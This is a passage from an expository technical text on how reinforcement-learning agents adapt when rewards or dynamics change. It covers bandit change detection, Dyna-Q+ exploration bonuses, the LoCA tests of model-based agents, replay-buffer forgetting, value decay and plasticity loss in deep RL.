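The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from the delay. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at $\alpha = \sqrt{\log T/T}$. For a million rounds, each is then about 3,700. Doubling $\alpha$ from there would add about 3,700 to the loss from exploring but reduce the loss from the delay by only about 1,850.

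The real delay also depends on the size of the change. In the bound Ding and colleagues prove, a change half as large can take four times as long to detect. The best rate also rises with the square root of the number of changes, which a designer seldom knows. Huang and colleagues avoid guessing that number by raising the rate each time the detector signals a change.

Huang and colleagues argue that forced exploration is necessary because efficient bandit algorithms try poor options too rarely. Such an algorithm tries a poor option about $\log T$ times over the whole run, while the detector needs about $\log T$ tries after the change. Collecting those could take a number of rounds proportional to $T$, so the run may end first. Only the number of tries matters to this argument, so a less efficient algorithm that tried each poor option about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ times on its own would not need forced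 exploration.

Their experiments support this argument only weakly. Over 10 million rounds with about 126 changes, average regret was about 20,700 with forced exploration and 22,300 without it. They ran each version only 20 times, and results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be chance. Both versions found about 121 changes, after an average delay of 35 rounds. With five options and the reported settings, forced tries of any one option would be about 35,000 rounds apart at first and still about 3,000 apart at the end, so they can have contributed little to detections that took 35 rounds. Most of the changes were probably visible in options the algorithm was already playing, whereas the theorem concerns changes that are not visible there.

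Detection itself made a much larger difference. In the shorter experiment with changes about every 1,000 rounds, adding a detector and a little forced exploration to klUCB cut its regret from about 14,600 to 3,700. But detectors need time between changes. When changes came every 32 rounds on average, the combinations detected only 2% to 6% of them.

### When forced exploration is unnecessary

If all options change at the same time, the algorithm can detect the change from whichever option it is playing. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of sensors in a factory. When the plant changes its mode of operation, or a part begins to fail, the relationships between many pairs of sensors shift together. Their algorithm compares older and newer results and resets when they disagree, without forced exploration.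 It keeps UCB's logarithmic regret when nothing changes, and comes close to the $\sqrt{T}$ limit when everything changes together. Almost all other algorithms for changing payoffs use forced exploration, which, as Komiyama and colleagues point out, accounts for most of their regret in a stable problem.

Forced exploration is also unnecessary if payoffs can only fall. An abandoned option can then become the best only if the preferred one gets worse, and the algorithm observes that drop because it is still choosing the preferred option. This is what happens when the safe action's reward drops and the agent switches without exploring. Besson and colleagues cite an algorithm by Seznec and others for these "rotting" bandits, which uses no forced exploration and can achieve logarithmic regret on some problems.

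Neither exception covers an agent that is no longer penalized for one particular action, because only that option has changed, and it has improved. An algorithm that relies on one of these exceptions also cannot easily check that the exception still holds, since the evidence against it would come from options the algorithm has stopped trying.

### A wall that closes and a wall that opens

A bandit player can try any option in any round, but an agent in a maze may have to walk a long way to reach one. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of agents that learn from experience and plan with a model of the world that they build as they go.

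Dyna-Q adds two steps to Q-learning. After each real move, the agent makes the usual update and then records the result in a table, which is its model. An entry might record that going north from one square led to another with a reward of 0. The agent then makes extra updates from the table, each time picking a square it has visited and an action it has taken there, and treating the recorded result as if it had just happened.

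These extra updates make learning much faster. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a maze with 47 squares and a reward of 1 at the goal. An agent without planning took about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route, while one that made 50 simulated updates per real move took about three. The simulated updates spread value back from the goal through the table, so the agent doesn't have to walk the same route repeatedly.

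The textbook then reports two experiments in which the maze changes. In the first, the blocking maze, a short route leads around the right-hand end of a wall. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters close this route and open a longer one around the left. Dyna-Q's model still predicts that the old route works, so the agent takes it and runs into the wall. The result of the failed move replaces the old entry in the table, and planning lowers the value of the squares that lead there. The agent wanders behind the wall without reward for a while, then finds the new opening and settles on the longer route.

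The second experiment, the shortcut maze, began with an open route around the left. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter route on the right and left the old one open. Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut in the next 3,000 steps. Its model still had a wall on the right, and every round of planning reused that entry, so planning made the agent less likely to explore there. The agent chose some moves at random, but it would have needed many in a row to reach the gap, as in the example with five junctions.

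Dyna-Q's model has the same weakness here as a replay buffer filled before a change. More computation doesn't help because it doesn't produce new observations.

### A bonus for what the agent has not tried lately

Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It keeps a count of the time steps $\tau$ since the agent last took each action in each square. When it plans, it replaces the remembered reward $r$ with

$$r + k\sqrt{\tau}$$

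where $k$ is a small constant. The longer an action has gone untried, the likelier it is that its result has changed, so the agent has more reason to test it. Dyna-Q+ can also plan with actions it has never taken in a square. It assumes at first that they lead nowhere and give no reward, and the bonus then makes them worth trying.

The Dyna-Q+ bonus grows much faster than UCB's. If an option goes untried from round 10,000 to round 1,000,000, its UCB bonus rises by only about 22%. In Dyna-Q+, an action untried for a million steps gets ten times the bonus of one untried for 10,000.

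Because the bonus is part of the simulated reward, planning also spreads it backward through the maze. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a bonus five moves away keeps 77% of its size at the agent's position. The agent can therefore plan a trip to a distant corner to test one action there. A bonus added only when the agent compares its immediate actions would not have this effect.

The safe-and-risky example shows how long the agent waits. The safe action pays 1, the model remembers −10 for the risky one, and $k$ is 0.1. If planning keeps the estimates up to date, and the safe action, which the agent has always just taken, gets no bonus, the agent tries the risky action again when

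$$-10 + 0.1\sqrt{\tau} > 1$$

The bonus has to exceed 11, so $\sqrt{\tau}$ has to exceed 110, which takes just over 12,100 steps. If the reward has risen to +5 by then, a single try replaces the −10 in the model with +5. The Q-learning agent had to wait for about a dozen real tries before its estimate recovered. Dyna-Q+ can make nearly all of those updates in simulation and switch almost immediately after the first try.

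### The price of rechecking

If the risky action still gives a reward of −10, the agent gets 11 less by trying it than by taking the safe action. The count for the risky action then returns to zero, and the agent tries it again 12,100 steps later. Over a million steps, it gets the bad result about 83 times and loses about 900 in reward. In a maze, the agent likewise keeps retrying every wall. Dyna-Q+ was ahead of Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, but its lead had begun to shrink, probably because it kept checking walls that had not moved.

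The agent waits longer to retry actions it remembers as worse. If an action looks worse than the preferred one by a gap $g$, the agent waits $(g/k)^2$ steps before trying it again. It retries an action with a remembered reward of −1 after 400 steps, and one with −100 after about a million. Each retry loses $g$ in reward, so retrying loses an average of $k^2/g$ per step, which shrinks as the gap grows. The agent is therefore more cautious about larger penalties, but also slower to discover that they are gone.

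The best interval depends on how often such penalties disappear. Suppose the risky action's reward rises to +5 at a random moment, after $D$ steps on average. If the agent checks every $L$ steps, the checks before the change cost about $11D/L$ in total. After the change, the agent loses 4 per step for an average of $L/2$ steps, or $2L$. The sum is smallest when

$$L = \sqrt{5.5\,D}$$

For a change expected after a million steps, the agent should check about every 2,350 steps, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.23. A $k$ of 0.1 gives an interval of 12,100 steps, which is right only if the expected wait is about 27 million steps. The agent can't estimate $D$ from its own records until it has seen such changes, so the designer has to supply a guess.

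This calculation treats a bad result as a loss that later rewards can make up. Theorems about bandits make a similar assumption. Garivier and Moulines assume that rewards lie within fixed limits, and Huang and colleagues cap the loss from any single round, noting that the worst-case regret could otherwise be infinite. With such a cap, a few thousand forced tries in a million rounds reduce the total reward only slightly. But in a clinical trial, each forced try gives a patient a treatment that the evidence so far suggests is worse. For a robot that avoids a staircase because it once fell there, one more fall could end the experiment. If a single failure is unacceptable, no rate of rechecking above zero is low enough, because any such rate eventually leads to another try.

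An agent with a model could sometimes avoid that choice. A designer who believes the penalty has gone can replace the −10 in the table with +5, and planning can update the agent's values before it takes any risk. This works only if the designer is right about the change and planning carries the new value back to the states where the agent makes its choices.

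## A reward changed near one goal: the LoCA tests

An agent that has collected a changed reward may still behave as before everywhere else, as in the example with the five junctions. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). They adapted it from neuroscience experiments that distinguish two ways of choosing. A *model-free* learner, such as a Q-learning agent, repeats actions that led to reward before. A *model-based* learner predicts the results of its actions, so one new fact can change its choices in many places at once.

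A LoCA environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2, and no reward anywhere else. In Phase 1, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2, and the agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has mastered the task. In Phase 2, T1 gives only 1, and every episode starts inside a small zone around T1. The agent cannot leave this zone, so the only reward it encounters is the new one at T1. In Phase 3, T1 still gives 1, but the agent again trains from starting points all over the environment. From time to time, the experimenters pause the learning, start the agent about midway between the goals, and record which one it reaches.

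The first test environment was a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount of 0.97 per step. At that discount, a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. In Phase 1, the best route therefore leads to T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. Once the reward at T1 is 1, the best route leads to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. The best direction reverses on almost every square outside the zone, although the agent has seen a change in only one corner.

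### What the agent has to work out

After Phase 1, an agent on a square 12 steps from each goal values the route to T1 at $4 \times 0.97^{12}$, or about 2.78, and the route to T2 at about 1.39. With the new reward, the route to T1 is worth only 0.69.

A Q-learning agent corrects its estimates inside the zone during Phase 2. It never visits the middle square, so the estimate there stays at 2.78 and the agent still heads for T1 when the experimenters put it back.

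A model-based agent can avoid this by changing the reward its model predicts at T1, leaving the rest of the model alone, and planning again from squares it has not revisited. It then finds that going to T1 is worth 0.69 and going to T2 is worth 1.39, so it turns toward T2.

Van Seijen and colleagues scored agents by their regret in Phase 3, which counts training steps weighted by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2 in time. An agent that always failed for 10,000 steps and then always succeeded would score 10,000. Q-learning scored about 39,500. Sarsa($\lambda$), a related on-policy method that passes each reward back along the whole recent path, scored about 14,900. An agent that kept a table of the environment and replanned fully at every step scored zero. It still scored zero when they cut its learning rate to a tenth, because it had time to finish learning in the first two phases.

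Having a model was not enough for an agent to adapt to the changed reward. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested agents whose models predicted the outcome several steps ahead instead of one. When learning the second task from scratch, the agent with a five-step model did better than the agent with a one-step model, with a regret of about 34,500 against 43,000. In the LoCA test it did far worse, with a regret of about 34,800 against 1,700. A five-step prediction depends on what the agent does during those five steps, and this agent had learned its predictions while heading for T1.

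### The experimenter finds the change

In the LoCA tests, the experimenter puts the agent where the reward changed, so the agent doesn't have to find the change on its own, which was the hardest part of the problem in the earlier cases. The sheet of glass that kept Solomon's dogs from jumping likewise made them experience the change. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) stress in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that the test isolates how new information spreads and does not measure exploration.

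The change is also in the direction that is easier to discover. The reward falls at T1, the goal the agent prefers, so an agent left to itself would go there and find the new reward. If the reward at T1 had instead started at 1 and risen to 4, an agent with a perfect planner and a remembered reward of 1 would keep going to T2, as Dyna-Q kept to its old route after the shortcut opened. That agent could score zero regret on LoCA and still never discover the improvement.

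### How well-known agents did

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by searching ahead in a learned model. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and T2 was at the bottom, with the car nearly stopped. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa($\lambda$).

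In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) replaced the regret score with a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible average reward in Phase 1 and again in Phase 2, while it is still training only inside the zone. They argue that a regret above zero reveals little about planning, since almost any learner recovers in Phase 3 once it can see the whole environment. On that view, MuZero's lower score may mean only that it relearned faster than Sarsa.

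They tested two more agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from camera images. PlaNet searches its learned model for a good sequence of actions at every step. DreamerV2 trains its policy on episodes that it simulates in its model. The task was a version of Reacher, in which the agent moves a two-jointed arm so that its tip rests on one of two targets in opposite corners.

| Agent | Task | Adapted in Phase 2? | Main cause of failure |
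|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Mountain Car | No | Out-of-date value targets |
| PlaNet | Reacher | No | Wrong reward model |
| DreamerV2 | Reacher | No | Wrong reward model |
| Linear Dyna | Mountain Car | No | Planning from artificial states |
| Adaptive linear Dyna | Mountain Car | Yes | |
| Neural Dyna-Q | Mountain Car | No | Wrong reward model |

MuZero searches only a few moves ahead and relies on a learned value function for everything beyond that. It trains this function partly on stored value targets, which it calculated when it visited each state. In Phase 2 it visits only the zone, so the stored targets for all other states still reflect a reward of 4. Wan and colleagues believe this explains at least part of MuZero's failure.

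The same fault appeared in a small grid. Two agents had identical one-step models and made one planning update per move. The agent that updated a state picked at random from the whole grid passed the test. The other updated only the state it was in and failed, although both had done equally well in Phase 1. The failing agent earned less than Sarsa($\lambda$) in Phase 2. Sarsa($\lambda$) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the failing agent mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. It was probably heading toward squares that still had their old high values, then turning back at the edge of the zone, where the values had fallen.

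### The replay buffer dilemma

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed for a different reason: their reward models were wrong. Both agents train their models on a large replay buffer, and early in Phase 2 nearly all of its contents come from Phase 1. A model fitted to a mixture of old and new results tends toward their average. If a share $p$ of the stored results at T1 are old, the predicted reward is about

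$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

This stays above T2's reward of 2 until $p$ drops below one third, so the agent needs more than twice as many new results as old ones before T1 looks worse. In Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' later tests, DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of Phase 2, as it would with an even mixture of old and new results.

The old data continued to hurt performance after the agent was free to move. Wan and colleagues tried many settings in Phase 3, and neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 reached 80% of the best possible reward with any of them if it had kept its buffer. DreamerV2 still went to the worse target after much longer training.

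To remove the outdated data, Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The predictions at T1 became correct, but those for the rest of the environment became badly wrong. The network uses the same weights for the whole environment, so training on one corner alone overwrote what it had learned about the others. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A smaller buffer causes the same problem more slowly, because data from the zone gradually replace the rest.

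The only agent that passed, adaptive linear Dyna, had no neural network. It divides the environment into many small overlapping tiles and learns a weight for each, so new experience changes only nearby predictions. It therefore doesn't need to replay old rewards to preserve its model. For planning, it stores the states it has visited without their rewards, so the store contains no outdated reward for T1. The agent came close to the best possible result even when half the car's moves were random. An earlier linear Dyna had failed because it planned from artificial states that never occur in the task. Wan and colleagues' neural version failed with every buffer size they tried, and with enough training in Phase 2 it forgot T2's reward entirely.

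### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which data the buffer discards. An ordinary full buffer drops its oldest entry, wherever that entry came from. Theirs drops the oldest entry near the new one. So each visit to T1 in Phase 2 removes an old entry from near T1 and leaves the data about T2 in place.

The agent has to learn which states are neighbours. At the start of training, it moves at random while a network learns to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to others. The network then stays fixed, and two states count as neighbours if the distance between their codes is below a set limit.

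With this buffer, a neural Dyna-Q agent passed the test in Mountain Car and in a small grid that it saw as an image. PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed in Reacher, and DreamerV2 also passed in a version where the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and still predicted T2's reward correctly. The new buffers were also much smaller. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

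PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of moves, and deleting single entries would break up those sequences, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues erased only the outdated reward for these agents and kept the record of the movement. That record remains correct because a move toward T1 still leads to T1.

In the small grid, some agents with ordinary large buffers also behaved almost optimally for a while in Phase 2, before their performance fell again. During that period, their buffers held more new results than old ones at T1 and still had enough data about the rest of the grid. A designer who stopped the experiment then would have concluded that the agent had adapted.

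With local forgetting, the buffer deletes an old result only when a new one arrives nearby, so an agent that avoids a place keeps its old data about it. If the agent in the safe-and-risky example used this buffer, the old −10 would stay there for as long as the agent stayed away, whereas an ordinary buffer would eventually drop it. The buffer should keep unvisited data about T2, whose reward has not changed, but it contains nothing that could distinguish that data from the record of a danger that has gone, which it should delete.

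### A separate model for each region

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits the model itself into parts. The agent explores at random, groups states by the rewards it found there, and gives each group its own model and its own data. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. It also trains a classifier to flag rewards unlike any it has seen. When one appears, the agent clears the data for that region, retrains only that region's model, and then plans with all three models.

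Three complete models took three times the memory and running time. Another version shares one network across the regions and gives each region only its own final part for predicting reward. After the change, the agent freezes everything except the part for the affected region. This version needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

Agents with partial models passed all four tasks that agents with local forgetting had passed, and adapted much faster. Alver and colleagues also made the test harder, first by adding noise to every reward and then by making the ground around T1 slippery in Phase 2 as well. The results were similar.

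The method suits this test unusually well, because LoCA has a few regions with clearly different rewards and only one reward changes. The classifier trains on examples of rewards that have not occurred before, so it might miss a change to a familiar value, such as a drop at T1 from 4 to 0. Both remedies also rely on random movement at the start to cover the environment, which it would not do in a task where the agent must pass through many junctions to reach a goal.

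### Newer agents

Deep agents have passed LoCA, but only in small tasks. A target in Reacher is about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer routes would also require better planning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2022 failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 to illustrate the problem. It concludes that newer methods for continual learning with world models have not been shown to let an agent revise what has changed while keeping what is still valid.

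Most of that newer work tries to prevent forgetting. *ARROW* (2026) gives DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, a buffer split into two halves, one for recent experience and one for a random sample of its whole history. This helps it remember earlier tasks. In a LoCA test, though, the random sample would keep supplying old results from T1.

Keeping the model accurate may not be enough either. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that when Dreamer-type agents never clear their buffers, their models and value estimates for old tasks survive later training, but the policy, which chooses actions, gets worse. Such an agent could therefore predict the right reward at T1 and still go the wrong way, unless it retrains its policy on simulated episodes from the places it no longer visits.

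Other experiments test when old data are worth keeping. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then halved the strength of its joints. They compared a buffer holding the full history with one holding only the latest 10,000 steps.

| Change in joint strength | Average score, full history | Average score, latest 10,000 steps |
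|---|---|---|
| None | 936 | 735 |
| Halved permanently | 177 | 323 |
| Halved and restored in turn | 481 | 290 |

Discarding old data helped only if the change was large and lasting. When Yang and colleagues reduced joint strength by 40% instead of 50%, keeping the full history worked better even though the change was permanent. With TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, discarding old data made no clear difference after permanent damage to a joint, but it still hurt performance when the old conditions returned.

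An agent can sometimes detect when to discard old data. In Yang (2026), *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, DreamerV3 monitors its errors in predicting movement and cuts its buffer to the latest 10,000 steps when those errors jump. After the experimenter doubled gravity, the agent detected the change within 200 to 1,000 frames in each of three runs, with no false alarms beforehand, and it recovered much better than an agent that kept all its data. But gravity affects the agent everywhere, while a reward that changed in one place would go undetected at least until the agent went there. Yang's detector would probably miss the change even then, because it tracks movement and not reward.

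## Deep learning agents in tasks that drift

Yang's agent discards old experience only when it detects a change. Störck and colleagues designed a method that needs no detector, because it continually makes every value estimate fade a little. They had in mind ageing machinery, such as the carts in a factory's transport system, which wear down at different rates. They call any such change *drift*. An agent that runs such a system has only that system to learn from and can't return it to its earlier condition.

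Their method, *space-sampled value decay*, adapts a model of how rodents choose, in which the estimates for options an animal passes over fade toward a baseline. Alongside each ordinary Q-learning update, the agent draws a state $s'$ at random from all possible states and changes the estimate of every action $a$ there:

$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\,b$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $\eta$ is the forgetting rate. The update requires neither a visit to $s'$ nor a reward. Estimates that the agent keeps testing recover from each small decay, while an estimate it never tests ends up at $b$. In a neural network, the rule becomes an extra training target at randomly drawn states. Each target is slightly closer to $b$ than the network's recent estimate for that state.

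### What the baseline decides

Suppose the agent last updated an estimate from experience $\tau$ steps ago, with an error of $\varepsilon$, and the true value $Q^*$ moves by at most $\Delta$ per step. If the estimate has decayed at every step since, Störck and colleagues prove that its error is now at most

$$(1-w)\,|Q^*-b| + w\,(|\varepsilon|+\Delta\tau), \qquad w=(1-\eta)^\tau$$

where $w$ is the share of the old estimate that remains. The bound is a weighted average of the baseline's error and the largest error the old estimate could have by now, so it is smallest at one extreme. If the baseline is closer to the truth, the agent should forget at once. If the old estimate is closer, it should not forget at all. The agent doesn't know which is closer, so a rate in between is a hedge. The bound is more informative about slow wear than about sudden changes. If a reward jumps by 15 just once,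 $\Delta$ has to be at least 15, and the bound then allows the old estimate another 15 of error at every step.

In the safe-and-risky example, the agent estimates the risky action's reward at −8.78. While the true reward is −10, this estimate is off by 1.22, and a baseline of 0 would be off by 10. Once the reward changes to +5, the old estimate is off by 13.78 and the baseline by only 5, so forgetting makes the estimate more accurate. But the agent still never tries the risky action again, because the estimate only rises toward 0, which is below the safe action's reward of 1.

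With a baseline of 2 and a forgetting rate of 1% per step, the estimate after $t$ steps is

$$2 - 10.78 \times 0.99^t$$

The risky action's estimate overtakes the safe action's after about 237 steps, if the safe action's estimate stays at about 1 because the agent keeps correcting it. The agent then tries the risky action. If the reward is now +5, one try raises the estimate to about 1.4, and the agent keeps choosing that action. If the reward is still −10, the try lowers the estimate only to about −0.1, and the agent tries again about 74 steps later. The agent loses about 0.15 per step to these retries, roughly half of what it lost by choosing at random 5% of the time. A forgetting rate of 0.1% would cut the loss to about 0.015 per step but delay the first retry to about 2,400 steps.

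The baseline therefore has to be higher than the value of the agent's preferred action, or forgetting will never lead the agent to retry another action. The designer has to know roughly what that value is. For example, a baseline of 2 would stop working if the value of the safe action rose to 3.

### Six tasks

Störck and colleagues added value decay to two standard off-policy agents, a *deep Q-network* (DQN) and *soft actor-critic* (SAC). DQN does Q-learning with a replay buffer and a neural network instead of a table. SAC is an actor-critic agent that is also rewarded for varying its choices.

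In three of the six tasks, the physics drifts. A cart that balances a pole loses motor force, the car in Mountain Car loses up to a quarter of its engine power, and the cart under an inverted pendulum gets lighter. In the other three, the reward flips. Two are versions of a lunar lander task, one with engines that are on or off and one with a continuous throttle. The lander has two landing pads, and the correct one switches about eight times in a million steps. In the third, ChooseBox, the agent picks up one of two boxes in a small room. The right box earns a reward between 1 and 10, depending on how fast the agent is, and the wrong box earns a penalty of the same size. The boxes swap roles every 500,000 steps without changing their appearance.

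The table shows the average total reward per episode over all of training, from ten runs per task. "Weight pull" is a penalty that pulls the network's weights back toward their starting values, and "resets" means periodically replacing the weights with random ones. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an on-policy policy-gradient method without a replay buffer.

| Task | Unmodified DQN or SAC | With value decay | Weight pull | Resets | PPO |
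|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 98.9 | 394.3 | 108.3 | 213.8 | **475.5** |
| Mountain Car | −187.3 | −177.3 | −171.9 | −187.3 | **−147.8** |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | **984.1** | 901.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lander, on/off engines | −280.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 | **24.1** |
| Lander, throttle | −25.7 | −0.3 | **1.5** | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | **1.6** | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Value decay did better than the unmodified agent in every task. PPO did better than value decay in three, probably because it keeps no outdated experience to learn from. However, PPO failed to learn ChooseBox, and its performance on the pendulum dropped sharply late in training. Value decay has an average rank of 2.0 over the six tasks and PPO 2.3, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the lander task with on/off engines, the unmodified DQN did worse than a copy that stopped learning after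 200,000 steps.

Forgetting explains only part of the gain. In Mountain Car every step gives a reward of −1, so no true value is above −1, yet the DQN's estimates near the goal rose far above zero. Estimates from a variant designed to curb overestimation still reached about 6,000. With value decay the estimates stayed within a few tens, and the car nearly always reached the goal. When Störck and colleagues removed the drift, value decay still improved learning in most of the tasks, which suggests that keeping estimates in a sensible range helps whether or not the task changes.

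When the boxes swap, the agent goes to its usual box and gets a penalty. When the engine weakens, the old way of driving stops working. In each case the agent's own behaviour exposes the change, as in the LoCA tests. None of the six tasks has an option that the agent avoids and that improves while its preferred option stays as good as before. Even so, the best agent in ChooseBox averaged a reward of only 1.6 per episode, out of a possible 10.

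The nearest evidence on avoided options comes from tasks that don't change but are hard to explore. DeepSea, a longer version of the five junctions, is a grid with $N$ rows where only one of $2^N$ sequences of moves reaches the treasure, and every step in the right direction carries a small penalty. With a high baseline, the DQN reliably found the treasure in grids of up to 50 rows. But Störck and colleagues lowered the baseline during training so that the agent would explore less, which would also give it much less reason to search again if the treasure moved later.

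The method also needs a way to draw plausible states at random. In ChooseBox, Störck and colleagues could generate any of the room's 2,016 arrangements, but no similarly simple procedure exists for camera images.

### Enough data but no learning

Value decay can send an agent back to an option, but the agent benefits only if its network can still learn from what it finds there. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network can become unable to learn from new data. They had a SAC agent collect 100 data points while learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. The agent then trained normally, but it still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

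An agent that behaves badly also collects bad data, so either the data or the network could have caused the failure. Nikishin and colleagues tested which it was by training another SAC agent on the same task with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to an identical agent with fresh weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues call this the *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

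Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 across a set of simulated control tasks. After a reset, the agent usually recovered its previous level within a few thousand steps because it could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance.

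Rewards did not change in these experiments. If they had, the fresh network would have relearned the outdated values from the buffer, because resets restore the ability to learn but do not supply the missing evidence that rewards have changed. The ChooseBox results are consistent with this, though the gap is small. The agent scored 0.4 with resets and 0.7 without them.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, dispute that overfitting is the cause. They repeated the first experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. Most agents eventually learned, but those given more updates at the start took longer. Their value estimates had grown enormous, even for the actions in the data, where an overfitted network would have been accurate. The agents needed new experience to bring those estimates down before they could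 learn. When the researchers rescaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, the estimates stayed reasonable and the agent started learning at once.

This complicates the earlier rule that overestimates correct themselves. An agent does get evidence against an inflated estimate, but it may need a very large amount before correcting it.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn, over a long series of changes. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this happened to Rainbow, an improved DQN, when it repeatedly cycled through a sequence of Atari games. On-policy agents have the same weakness. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several remedies from other settings failed, some doing worse than no remedy, while "regenerative" methods, such as the weight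 pull above, consistently helped. Lost plasticity might therefore explain PPO's late drop on the pendulum, though Störck and colleagues did not test for it.

According to *AltNet* (2025), the cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, and full resets make performance drop sharply. Such a drop matters when the agent controls a real machine. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a partial theory that the training signal reaching the network's weights shrinks as training continues. Its method restores the signal by changing how much each replayed sample counts.

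Runaway values and lost plasticity may both harm agents, but in different conditions. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three control tasks with added noise. Plasticity fell most early in training, and on the two harder tasks, resets helped more as the agent's observations became noisier. In the hardest settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss.

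How suddenly the task changes seems to matter too. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that networks trained on image and text tasks, without reinforcement learning, kept much more of their ability to learn when one task blended into the next than when the switch was abrupt. A network might therefore cope better with a penalty that fades than with one that disappears suddenly, but Liu and Mou did not test rewards.

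Some apparent failures to learn come from limits on what the agent can observe. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid world in which an agent sees only its surroundings and collects mushrooms whose rewards can change without notice. Remedies for plasticity loss helped somewhat, but giving the agent a memory of recent observations helped more. Even with this memory, agents did worse than simple search procedures.

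### How much old experience to keep

A network that can still learn may be learning from outdated data. Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, trained agents in a three-dimensional maze where horizontal arms ended in a reward of 1 and vertical arms in a penalty of 1. After 200,000 steps, they swapped the reward and the penalty. Each agent had a replay memory of either 100,000 or 500,000 steps. The two model-free agents, one of them a DQN variant, recovered faster with the smaller memory.

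The reason is how long each memory keeps data from before the swap. The smaller memory is half new 50,000 steps after the swap and entirely new after 100,000. The larger one starts with all 200,000 steps from before the swap, so it takes another 200,000 steps to become half new and 500,000 to become entirely new. If the agent visits an arm equally often before and after the swap, the average reward stored for that arm changes sign when the memory is about half new.

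Corneil and colleagues' own agent, VaST, did about equally well with either memory size. VaST uses its neural network only to sort camera images into a limited number of states, and keeps rewards in a separate table that it uses for planning. Old images are still valid training data for the network when the rewards change, so a long memory does no harm.

Some buffers make the problem worse by replaying surprising experiences more often. Once an agent has adapted to a change, its old experiences become the surprising ones because they don't match its new estimates. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, therefore trained a classifier to distinguish the latest rewards from slightly earlier ones. If it succeeds, something has changed, and the agent then replays more often the old experiences whose estimated values the change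 has affected least. After a large change in friction and joint damping, a simulated running robot scored about 9,900 with this method and 5,200 with ordinary prioritized replay. The best of the other methods scored about 8,000. Without a change, all the methods scored roughly the same.

In both experiments, the agents encountered the change because they kept behaving as before. Duan and colleagues' classifier, like the detectors in the earlier cases, would miss an improvement in a place the agent no longer visits. If only the vertical arms of the maze had improved, the old penalties would have dropped out of a small memory, but the agent would have collected no new rewards from those arms. Its behavior would then depend on how the network treats an estimate that no data supports.

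### Forgotten dangers

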